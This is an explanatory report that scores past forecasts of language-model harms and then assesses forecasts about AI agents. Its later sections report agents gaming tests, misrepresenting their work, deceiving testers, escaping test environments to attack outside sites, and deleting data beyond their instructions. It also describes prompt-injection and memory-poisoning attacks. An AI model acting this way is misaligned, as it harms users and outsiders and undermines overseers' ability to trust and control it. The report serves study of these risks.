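- **Software.** Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used open-source project curl, estimated in 2025 that about 20% of the security reports it received were worthless AI output and only about 5% described a real weakness. The project stopped paying for reports in January 2026.

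Editors and programmers had relied on writing taking effort. Someone who needed a week to write a story would not send 50 bad ones, and a detailed bug report usually came from someone who had found a bug. Language models removed most of the effort of writing but not the effort of reading. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues similarly found that complex writing had been a sign of a better scientific paper, but became a sign of a worse one among papers written with a model's help.

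Better models won't necessarily solve this. By spring 2026 Stenberg was reporting that most of the worthless reports had gone and many of the new ones were good, but that there were more reports than ever. Volunteers then had to fix real weaknesses faster, which was better than reading worthless reports but still more work. AI could also help read submissions, although an editor who uses it to reject stories will sometimes reject a good one.

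Weidinger and colleagues came close to forecasting this harm in their 2021 DeepMind report. Besides the flooded public consultation, they described how two academic publishers withdrew 120 computer-generated papers in 2014, and they suggested that language models could make such papers harder to detect. But they treated both cases as deception, in which the harm comes from people believing the text. At *Clarkesworld*, the harm came from having to read the text, whether or not anyone believed it.

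### Does an exclusion count as a miss?

Weidinger and colleagues stated their limits and referred readers to work on images, and that work warned about sexual deepfakes. Penalising them for the omission would reward forecasters who add a vague line about every subject. In 2023, Weidinger and other DeepMind researchers published a broader taxonomy that included images, audio and video. Li and colleagues used it as one of their starting points.

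The abstract of the 2022 paper calls the taxonomy "comprehensive", but the paper describes its limits in a later section that many readers will have skipped. People also used the taxonomy more broadly than intended. Slattery and colleagues, for example, based a classification of AI risks in general on it. A company that used the original list as a checklist for a chatbot with an image generator would have found no entry for fake nudes.

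The boundary also became outdated because it followed the technology of 2021, when text and image systems were mostly separate products. By 2026 a user could type a sentence to a chatbot and get a picture back. Weidinger and colleagues noted that several of their insights would carry over to such systems, but did not say which ones. If they had drawn the boundary around kinds of harm, they might have listed sexual humiliation, which can be done with text alone as well as with images.

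The exclusion was therefore reasonable, but it had a drawback, mainly for readers who assumed that one team's list covered the whole field.

### Verdicts

The wider field underestimated sexual deepfakes, though this was not a forecasting failure by DeepMind. They have since become one of the clearest examples of generative AI hurting people who never chose to use it. Researchers had seen the harm before 2021, and it grew because fakes became cheaper and easier to make, as "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" predicted. But that very long report gave the harm only a few paragraphs, did not discuss children and underestimated the role of downloadable models.

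**It is too early to score the forecast about biological and chemical weapons.** DeepMind's omission would look much worse after a single successful attack.

The forecasts missed the burden that machine-written text places on editors and volunteers. It appeared within three months of ChatGPT's release, and the 2021 report contained most of what was needed to predict it. The harm to each person is modest, and nobody has measured the total, so this was a smaller error than the one on fraud.

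## Which forecasting habits did well

Almost every risk on DeepMind's list has happened in some form, but the list was a poor guide to how much harm each would do. The table gives the verdicts, including those on harms the list left out.

| Risk | Did it happen? | Scale | Predicted mechanism | Timing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation in text | Yes | Small reach | Half right | Within two years | Over-predicted |
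| Fraud | Yes | Large losses | Mostly right | Within three years | Under-predicted |
| Cheating | Yes | Very common | Right | Fast | Under-predicted |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Marked rise, no totals | Mostly wrong | Late, mainly 2026 | Under-predicted |
| False information in general | Yes | Common, mostly minor | Right but incomplete | Early | About right |
| Invented court citations | Yes | Over 2,300 decisions | Partly right | Within a year | Under-predicted |
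| Bad medical advice | Yes | Few documented injuries | Right in one clear case | Clear case by 2025 | Not yet scorable |
| Trust in humanlike chatbots | Yes, but causes disputed | Dozens of lawsuits | Partly right | Within a year | Under-predicted |
| Toxic language | Yes | Now rare in major chatbots | Right | Early | Over-predicted |
| Discrimination | Unproven outside tests | Unknown | Partly right | Unclear | Not yet scorable |
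| Weaker performance in some languages | Yes | Very many people | Right | Early | About right |
| Leaks of memorised data | Rarely outside tests | Little documented harm | Right in tests | Early in tests | Over-predicted |
| Leaks of users' chats | Yes | Hundreds of thousands of chats | Not forecast | From 2023 | Under-predicted |
| Inferring private facts | Mostly in tests | Unknown | Right in tests | Within about a year | Not yet scorable |
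| Surveillance and censorship | Yes | Unknown | Close match | Within three years | Not yet scorable |
| Jobs and inequality | Signs among young workers | Disputed | Unclear | Unclear | Right to doubt mass unemployment; rest not yet scorable |
| Creative work | Yes | Small measured losses | Partly right | Within months | Moderately under-predicted |
| Energy use | Yes | Growing | Right | Early | About right |
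| Unequal access | Yes | Billions of people | Right | Within three years | About right |
| Sexual deepfakes (out of scope) | Yes | Widespread | Right in other forecasts | Before 2021 | Under-predicted by the wider field |
| Biological and chemical weapons (omitted) | No confirmed case | None known | No forecast | No forecast | Not yet scorable |
| Too much machine-written text (omitted) | Yes | Unmeasured | Not forecast | Within three months | Missed |

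In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues labelled all three over-predicted harms "observed". They labelled fraud, cheating, cyberattacks, humanlike chatbots and creative work only "anticipated", and all five turned out worse than their short entries suggested. This pattern partly reflects how the forecasters worked, but it also comes partly from the scoring. They wrote more about observed risks, so an observed risk had to cause more harm to match its forecast weight.

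### Extending failures already measured in models

By 2021, researchers had measured toxic text, stereotypes, false statements, memorised data and weak performance in some languages. Forecasts based on these measurements usually got the mechanism of harm right. Those about false information and weak performance in some languages were also about right on scale.

Toxic language and memorised data did less harm than expected. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) found that larger versions of Anthropic's models produced steadily more toxic text. Developers could measure toxicity, so they could train against it, and their later training brought it down. Extending the earlier trend would therefore have wrongly predicted ever more abusive chatbots. Memorisation also grew with model size, but information leaked in a laboratory test harms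 no one unless a stranger finds it and uses it.

This habit also doesn't help forecasters find harms that nobody has seen yet. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". They divide possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. DeepMind's two labels roughly cover the first two groups. The overload of magazines and software projects fit neither, although the 2021 report contained most of the clues.

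Carpenter and colleagues suggest that one team should write detailed scenarios and insurance underwriters should then estimate their likelihood and cost. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one official exercise, they estimate what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. Nothing on DeepMind's list is nearly as specific, which is one reason the list is so hard to score.

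### Borrowing from older technologies

Some analogies with older technologies worked well. Research on industrial robots led Weidinger and colleagues to doubt that mass unemployment was near, and they have been right so far, although most American workplaces still don't use AI. Jevons' paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that using coal more efficiently increased total consumption, was a good guide to data centers. Dinan and colleagues learned from Siri's bad advice about alcohol and painkillers that an assistant could sound competent in an emergency when it wasn't. Face-swapped pornography from 2017 showed that many people would use image generators to make sexual images of real people.

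Other analogies were less useful. The worry about female-voiced assistants has faded, partly because companies could offer other voices. Bots flooded a public consultation in 2017, but flooding social media with generated text has had little visible effect. The computer-generated papers that publishers withdrew in 2014 were a good precedent for what later happened to journals. However, DeepMind's researchers took them as a warning about deception and missed the problem of overload.

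The flooded consultation is an exception to the rule that an analogy works when the people involved have the same motives and fails when it rests on a feature that a company can change. Propagandists still had the same motive, but the analogy failed.

Safety practices from other fields are also hard to apply to AI. The AI Incident Database's *Representation and Imagination for Preventing AI Harms* reports that only 24% of the incidents in the database at the time concerned physical health and safety, the kind of harm that laboratory tests and certification can address. More than half involved harm to social and political systems, psychology or civil liberties.

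In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) tried to make borrowing more systematic. Their system compares a new AI product with 2,034 past incidents and picks out the most relevant. A language model rated its choices above those of a simpler method in 86% of comparisons. This tested whether the past incidents seemed relevant, but the researchers did not check whether similar harms later occurred.

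### Asking what becomes cheaper for people with a motive

This habit has the best record in forecasting deliberate harm. Scammers wanted to write to more victims, some students wanted to avoid writing essays, and some people wanted fake nudes of women they knew. Clients also wanted cheaper copywriting, though they meant no harm to the writers they stopped hiring. In each case, the technology reduced the effort or expense that had been holding people back.

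A simple calculation shows why a lower cost can matter so much in fraud:

profit per target = chance of success × money gained − cost of contact

Suppose a scam earns $2,000 from one target in 10,000, or an average of 20 cents per target. If paying a worker to contact each target costs 50 cents, the scam loses money. If a model cuts that cost to 5 cents, the scammer makes 15 cents per target and has a reason to contact as many people as possible.

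Disinformation is the main counterexample to this habit. Propagandists had a motive and their costs fell, but what they mostly lacked was attention, and publishing a hundred times as many posts doesn't attract a hundred times as many readers. A forecaster therefore also has to ask whether cost was the main obstacle. Cost wasn't the main obstacle to cyberattacks either, at least until models could complete long tasks reliably.

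Forecasters can also overlook a motive. Jack Clark helped OpenAI announce GPT-2 in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) thought the most disruptive use of language models had probably been low-grade content written to make money online. OpenAI's list of possible misuses had left this out. The people who sent bad stories to *Clarkesworld* had much the same motive.

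Asking about motives does not help predict harms that nobody wants, such as invented citations in a lawyer's work or a company's chatbot encouraging a suicide.

### Studying the bare model apart from products

DeepMind's researchers mostly assessed the language model itself and left out harms that depend on a specific application. A good argument for this is that a flaw in a model can affect every product built on it. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game that ran on a version of GPT-3. The game seemed to have one narrow purpose, but players found ways to make it discuss any subject, which gave them access to almost everything the model could do.

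But several of the forecasts' worst misses were harms that came from what companies built around the model. Users' chats leaked through share buttons and unprotected databases. Chatbots became more sycophantic when OpenAI trained them on users' ratings. Grok's image generator did so much harm partly because anyone could use it by publicly replying to a photograph. Hacking tools let models carry out attacks that they could previously only describe.

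Products also determine who can misuse a model. Clark recalls that OpenAI's staff asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with GPT-2, although few organisations had comparable skills and money. Clark thinks much of the annoying or disruptive use came later, after interfaces such as ChatGPT made the technology easy for anyone to use.

Some researchers now identify harms by studying deployed products. *RealHarm* (2025) reviews more than 700 incidents, mostly from the AI Incident Database, and derives ten categories of hazard for companies that deploy language models. This approach would catch problems that testing the model on its own misses, but only after they have happened to someone.

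### Treating current capability as the limit

Weidinger and colleagues set aside risks that depended on capabilities several years away. For about three years, this did little to reduce the accuracy of their forecasts. Cheating, romance scams and emotional dependence needed fluent text, which models could already produce. This approach failed for cyberattacks, because the models of 2021 could not operate hacking tools. It also led Tamkin and colleagues to expect human propagandists to remain cheaper than models.

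Ganguli and colleagues explained in February 2022 why current capability is a bad guide. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and it falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, data and parameters. For computing power, the relationship is roughly:

loss = a × C^(−b)

C is the amount of computing power, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. If b is 0.05, for example, ten times as much computing power cuts the loss by about 11%. The formula lets a company estimate a model's loss before building it.

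However, loss is an average over all kinds of text, and any one skill is a tiny part of that average. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a season's average temperature is easier to predict than the temperature on a particular day. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version was correct 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter version 80%. Someone who had tested only the small models would have had little reason to expect such a large improvement.

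Predicting what people will use a model for is even harder. To illustrate this, Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend, a task they think no language model should do. Their largest model was right 63% of the time, while COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool for American courts, was right 66% of the time. When the prompt included race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.2 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.9 times for COMPAS. Nobody had trained the model for this task, and its developers would not have known about the ability or the bias without testing it on the task.

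The limit also changes as old capabilities become cheaper. Clark estimated that the cost of training a model like GPT-2 had fallen from at most $100,000 in 2019 to at most $500 in 2024. A forecast that a harm is beyond most people's means can therefore become outdated even if the best models stop improving.

### Research on older technology forecasts

Forecasters in other fields have had similar trouble predicting effects. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked predictions by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Experts were at most slightly more accurate than non-experts.

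Computing has been easier to forecast than most technologies. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. About 80% of their forecasts about computers and communication were good, compared with fewer than half overall. Albright suggested this was because computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967.

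Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, got a similar result. Ten US Army experts graded 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the year 2020, from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true. The average was 0.76, with 0.87 for information technologies and 0.65 for physical ones. But the experts gave full marks to any technology that existed as a tested system, was on sale or was in experimental use. DeepMind's list would also score very well if most of its harms only had to have occurred somewhere. Kott and Perconti also did not count technologies that the forecasters had missed, which they call a "profound limitation". The same method applied to DeepMind's list would ignore the overload of editors and the leaks of users' chats.

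Forecasts look much worse when they have to get the date right. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) allowed an error of 30% of the forecast period, so a ten-year forecast could be three years early or late. According to Kott and Perconti's summary, about 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Events were as likely to happen before the forecast date as after it.

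This fits the record of DeepMind's list, which came from expert workshops and a review of earlier research. The list did well on whether harms would happen, but their timing varied, with cheating spreading quickly and cyberattacks taking years. Clark came to a similar conclusion about GPT-2. All the misuses OpenAI listed happened, but mostly later, with much better models, and with less serious effects than OpenAI had expected. Clark thinks AI forecasters have a poor record on timing, scale and severity.

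That judgement on severity dates from June 2024, before the FBI counted $893 million in AI-related losses and the attacks of autumn 2026. It now seems to understate two of the listed misuses, impersonation and phishing, which suggests that severity is hard to judge even five years later.

The US National Academies argue that a forecast can succeed without being accurate. The warning about toxic language is a good example. It overestimated the harm partly because developers acted on the problem.

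### Did harms lag behind capability or follow adoption?

Recent forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI can do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off. AI researchers did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

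The size of the errors varied by benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Cyberattacks were also the harm for which DeepMind's assumptions about capability mattered most.

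Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026. *Grading my 2024 AI predictions*, a forecaster's self-assessment, also describes test scores rising quickly and real-world effects arriving more slowly than expected. The forecaster had predicted that fake personas would flood social media during an election, which DeepMind had also feared, and marked that prediction "unclear".

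The dates suggest that the delay between a capability and the harm it causes depends on the harm. In the following three cases, harm followed adoption. The chatbot in the Belgian suicide case ran on GPT-J, which anyone could already download when Ganguli and colleagues wrote their paper, a year before the death was reported. GPT-3 could write a passable essay in 2020, but cheating took off only after ChatGPT made this free and easy. Magazines had too many machine-written stories within three months of ChatGPT's release.

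Cyberattacks depended on both capability and adoption. Models had to become reliable enough to complete a long series of steps, and attackers needed cheap access to them. Harm to employment may now depend mainly on wider adoption, while any useful help with biological weapons probably still depends on capability. Wider adoption doesn't always increase harm. Recorded cases of fake court citations fell during 2026 even as more lawyers used AI.

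The 2021 and 2022 forecasts underestimated several harms mainly because they underestimated how many people would soon use language models. Better predictions of models' test scores would have helped forecast cyberattacks, but would have helped much less with cheating or emotional dependence.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

About twenty risks are too few to rank the habits reliably. If a habit is useless and each forecast based on it has an even chance of doing well, it will still succeed in at least four of five cases about 19% of the time. Among five useless habits, at least one would do that well about 65% of the time (1 − 0.81⁵). Rao and colleagues had hundreds of risks and incidents, so they could calculate confidence intervals for their comparisons. Similar calculations for twenty hand-picked cases would mean little.

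The cases also overlap. Fraud, cheating and the overload of editors all grew because fluent text became cheap to produce, so they are closer to one success for the question about costs than to three. The leaks of users' chats count only against the focus on bare models, while cyberattacks also count against the assumption about capability.

Hindsight is a more serious problem. It is easy to see now that cost was the main obstacle for scammers and getting attention was the main one for propagandists, but many informed people in 2021 believed that cheap text would transform propaganda. A fair test would require choosing the habits in advance, applying them to a new set of risks and having someone else score the results.

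DeepMind's researchers also did not rank the risks they listed, so they may have written three sentences on fraud because they lacked research to cite, not because they thought fraud would be minor.

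## What the record implies for forecasts about AI agents

Researchers are now listing the harms that AI agents might cause, much as they did for language models in 2021. Agents act through tools, accounts and other software, so a mistake can directly delete a file or make a payment. One forecast, *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), is already old enough to check. It was published nine months before DeepMind's taxonomy.

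### Badly specified goals

Kenton and colleagues looked at harm that nobody intends, rather than deliberate misuse. Developers know roughly what they want a system to do, but have to express it through training data, a reward and a training method. Kenton and colleagues call a mistake at this stage misspecification. The system then learns what the developers specified, even where that differs from what they meant.

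Suppose a company rewards a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests. If an honest attempt passes 40% of the time and editing the tests always works, editing them earns 2.5 times as much reward on average, so training will favour it unless something else counts against it. Kenton and colleagues called this objective gaming. One of their examples was a 2020 system for summarising text. Its developers trained it to score well with a second model that predicted human ratings, and eventually people rated its summaries poorly even though the second model scored them highly.

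The same process can reward deception. By the paper's definition, a system deceives someone if it gives a false impression and the person responds in a way that benefits the system, for instance by raising its reward. Withholding information can count. The definition doesn't require intent, and a false answer that earns the system nothing counts as an error.

Manipulation also has to benefit the system, but it works by bypassing a person's reasoning, distorting their beliefs or emotions, or pressuring them. Kenton and colleagues were particularly concerned that a system might manipulate the people who rate its answers, or persuade someone to give it more freedom, such as internet access.

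"Alignment of Language Agents" (2021) discusses "language agents" that can only produce text. It contrasts them with "delegate agents", which act on a person's behalf, and suggests that text-only systems would probably be easier to control. Many of today's agents both produce text and act on a person's behalf, because people have connected language models to email, payment systems and computer code.

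### How the 2021 forecast has held up

Researchers can now easily produce objective gaming in tests. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 model to win at chess against a program it could not beat. The model hacked the game in 88% of runs and never won fairly. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted hacks in 36% of runs.

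The newest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI security company. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, the results for 20 models ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

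Such a wide range suggests that developers have a lot of influence over cheating. Even within one company, Google, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, about an eighth of the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Forecasters who predict how often AI agents will cheat therefore need to specify which agents they mean.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested whether instructions stop models from cheating, using 22 models and 23 cybersecurity exercises. A detailed list of forbidden behaviour, with a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate by about three quarters, from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and in four models a prompt against cheating increased it. Missing instructions therefore don't explain all of the cheating. The rest may come from training, where Kenton and colleagues expected many of the mistakes to occur.

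There is also good evidence of deception. Britain's AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In another of the institute's tests, an agent tried to trick a person into running malicious code, according to Stanciuc (2026, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*). The agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web (2026, *Los agentes de OpenAI y Anthropic ya mintieron en una prueba*).

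Deception happens in real work too. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. One agent reported that it had converted a set of software tests, although it had deleted one it couldn't convert. At that rate, a team running 50 sessions a week would get about one seriously misleading report weekly.

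The warning about manipulation fits chatbots better than agents. The paper's first example of a manipulative tactic was praise, and training on people's approval later made chatbots flatter their users. The idea that a system would have to persuade someone to give it internet access now looks dated, since people have given agents that access without being persuaded.

These rates are all uncertain. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that both people and language models can be unreliable judges of cheating, and instead plants opportunities to cheat so that software can automatically detect when an agent takes them. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so an agent that rarely cheats in tests might cheat more in real use.

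Kenton and colleagues were right about the behaviour and much of the mechanism. It is too early to judge whether they were right about the amount of harm, because most of the evidence comes from tests.

### Current forecasts about agents

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control. The report also distinguishes risks with documented harms, a stricter test than DeepMind's "observed" label, from risks that are more uncertain but could be severe.

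In April 2025 Microsoft's AI Red Team, which looks for weaknesses by attacking AI systems, published a more technical taxonomy of the ways agents can fail. It separates failures that are new to agents from older ones that agents could make worse. In a case study, the team planted a false instruction in an email assistant's memory, which later caused the assistant to forward private messages. The attack worked 40% of the time, and more than 80% of the time when the assistant's own instructions required it to check its memory before replying.

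OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a list of the top ten risks for "agentic applications" in December 2025. The list begins with goal hijacking, in which an attacker redirects an agent, and ends with rogue agents.

The main harms on these lists can be sorted by the best public evidence for each:

| Forecast harm | Best evidence by December 2026 | Status |
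|---|---|---|
| Destructive mistakes by agents with too much access | Deleted databases and family photos | Incidents |
| Hijacking an agent through text it reads | A trading bot's transfer of $200,000 in tokens | Incidents |
| Abuse of an agent's powers over accounts | Takeovers of Instagram accounts | Incidents |
| Malicious add-ons for agents | Add-ons for the agent OpenClaw that reportedly stole login details | Incidents |
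| False instructions planted in an agent's memory | Microsoft's email assistant | Mainly tests |
| Agents that deceive outsiders to get round a restriction | The British test | Tests |
| Failures that spread through many organisations' agents | No confirmed public case | Not yet seen |
| Lasting loss of control | No confirmed public case | Not yet seen |

Some events don't fit easily into this table. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026). OpenAI later disclosed further escapes, including one in which an agent broke into a real website (Constantin, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, 2026). The agents were being tested, but the organisations they attacked had not agreed to take part, so for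 them these were incidents.

### Three incidents

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on their own computers. According to an entry that Atherton added to the AI Incident Database, the agent reportedly tried to delete her emails despite her commands to stop. By Yue's account, she had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval, and this had worked on a smaller inbox. She suspected that her real inbox was so large that the software condensed its record of the conversation and lost her instruction. If she was right, the agent failed because it lost a clear instruction, not because of an attacker or a badly specified goal.

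In late May, Meta's AI support bot reportedly let people take over high-profile Instagram accounts. The motive was familiar, since thieves have long tried to trick human support staff into giving them access to other people's accounts. The account owners could be harmed without ever using the bot.

Earlier that month, an X user reportedly got a trading bot linked to Grok to transfer $200,000 in crypto tokens by sending it an encoded message. The case resembles prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. A language model receives its owner's instructions and any outside text as a single sequence. Developers train models to give priority to the owner, but nothing in the sequence guarantees that a model will ignore a command in an email or on a web page. A filter that looks for suspicious wording may also miss an encoded message.

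Models vary as much in their resistance to prompt injection as they do in cheating. In Gray Swan's tests with 15 kinds of attack, attacks succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to 东方财富网. Even 2.3% may be too high for an agent that handles money. If every attempt had an independent 2.3% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed is about 90% (1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that resists one message will often resist similar ones, but an attacker can easily keep trying new wording.

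### Who has a motive, and who gets hurt

Forecasters had the best record on deliberate harm when they asked what would become cheaper for people who already had a motive. For agents, that question points first to theft, because a thief can send a message for almost nothing and one success can yield as much as the agent is able to transfer.

People who wouldn't think of themselves as criminals may also try to manipulate AI agents. In May 2026, a petition to a Brazilian labour court reportedly contained hidden text meant to influence an AI system called Galileu. Litigants have a motive to do this, and hiding a sentence in a document takes no technical skill. Sellers will have a similar motive to influence shopping agents, as will job applicants to influence agents that screen CVs. None of these people needs to steal anything, so a forecast based on reports of cybercrime could miss them.

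The failed forecast about disinformation is a reason to check whether cost is the main obstacle. An attacker who can afford to send messages to AI agents still needs to hijack one that controls something valuable. What companies let their agents do without approval is therefore likely to predict future losses better than the price of sending messages.

Forecasters should also consider harm to people who never chose to use an agent. Several agent incidents fit the pattern that Li and colleagues found, in which most victims had not used the system. In February 2026, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used charting program, rejected a change that a coding agent had proposed. The agent then allegedly published a blog post attacking the volunteer personally. In another case, an agent reportedly completed a task that a software project had reserved as a learning exercise for a new contributor.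 The second harm is minor, but it resembles the overload of editors and programmers.

OWASP wrote its top ten for organisations that build and run agents. It is useful for protecting their systems, but much less of it concerns outsiders who have to deal with what the agents do.

### Ordinary use

Many of the known failures involved no attacker. Between February and April 2026, Atherton added seven incidents in which agents or coding tools failed during normal work and five that involved cyberattacks or other deliberate misuse. In one of the seven, an agent from the coding company Cursor reportedly deleted the main database of a business called PocketOS while working on a task in a test environment. In another, Anthropic's Claude Cowork allegedly deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos while tidying a desktop.

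A much larger collection shows a similar pattern. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 complaints about agents from public posts, which nobody has verified. A language model sorted them and could give each more than one label:

| Label | Share of complaints |
|---|---|
| Overeagerness | 43.4% |
| Destructive actions | 17.2% |
| Unauthorised access | 6.6% |
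| Reward hacking (objective gaming) | 6.0% |

The harm was negligible or minor in 79% of cases and severe in 3.4%. The online complaints suggest that users notice agents exceeding their instructions more often than gaming their objectives. But people who complain online are not a representative sample of users, and they may not notice when an agent has gamed its objective.

A forecaster who thinks only about attackers will recommend filters and stricter identity checks to prevent harm. These would not have saved the family photos, but a backup would have.

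### Do agents differ in kind?

Lessons from chatbots may not apply to agents. Most harms from language models after 2022 required a person to act on the output. A lawyer had to file the invented citation, and a scammer had to send the message. These people sometimes caught the model's mistakes, but an agent can act before anyone has read its output.

As a rough illustration, suppose one in 10,000 of an agent's actions is destructive and a typical task takes 200 actions. About 2% of tasks will then include a destructive action (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02), or about 20 a week for a company that runs 1,000 tasks a week. If a person checked every action and caught 90% of the destructive ones, about two such tasks a week would remain. But nobody can carefully check 200,000 actions a week, and avoiding that work is the main reason to use an agent.

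The objection does weaken some of the lessons. Asking about people's motives won't predict an agent's attack on Hugging Face, because nobody wanted the attack. Forecasters also have to ask which behaviour training rewards, as Kenton and colleagues did. The delay between adoption and harm may shrink, since one user can set many agents to work at once. Current capability is an especially poor guide. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier, and newer models can complete much longer tasks. The incidents so far are also weak evidence about the chance of a lasting loss of control, for the same reason that a few years without an AI-assisted biological attack are weak evidence about that risk.

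Other lessons apply even more strongly to agents. Attackers are still people, and they still seek profit. Outsiders are more exposed when no person is there to notice that an agent is about to harm them. Product design also matters more, because it determines what an agent can access. Companies can still require a person's approval for the few actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database or sending a large payment. If Yue's explanation is correct, the surrounding software should enforce that requirement so that the model can't lose it.

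The difference is therefore real, but it mostly affects how quickly harm can happen and how severe it can be.

### A forecast that someone can score

"Attackers may hijack AI agents to steal money" would fit easily on any of the current lists, but it gives no date and doesn't say whether to expect one theft or a million. A scorable version might read:

> There is a 70% chance that by 30 June 2028 the AI Incident Database will list at least one event from 2027 in which text from an outsider reportedly caused an AI agent to send money or crypto tokens worth at least $1 million without its owner's permission.

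The threshold is five times the reported loss from the Grok-linked bot, so a repeat of that case would not meet it. The extra six months give editors time to add late reports. The word "reportedly" is necessary because the database records allegations.

The choice of source matters because the same event could make a forecast right under one definition and wrong under another. The legal definitions that Sidhu and colleagues compared are narrower than the database's. The EU's AI Act counts "serious harm to property" as a serious incident, but whether a $1 million theft from a large company qualifies is debatable. California's SB 53 covers a much narrower set of events, such as loss of control that causes death or injury. It would probably exclude an ordinary theft, but it includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer, even if nobody has been hurt yet.

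The 70% is a judgement. A similar theft has reportedly happened already, agents are likely to control more money in 2027, and a single case anywhere in the world would make the forecast correct. But companies that lose money this way may keep quiet, and someone would have to establish publicly that outside text caused the payment.

For a single forecast, the Brier score is just the squared gap between probability and outcome. At 70%, the forecast would score (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the theft happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Other probabilities would give different scores:

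| Probability given | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

Raising the forecast from 70% to 95% would improve the score by about 0.09 if the theft happens and worsen it by about 0.41 if it doesn't. One result would still be weak evidence of the forecaster's skill, because even well-judged 70% forecasts fail three times in ten. A list of 20 agent harms written this way would provide much better evidence.
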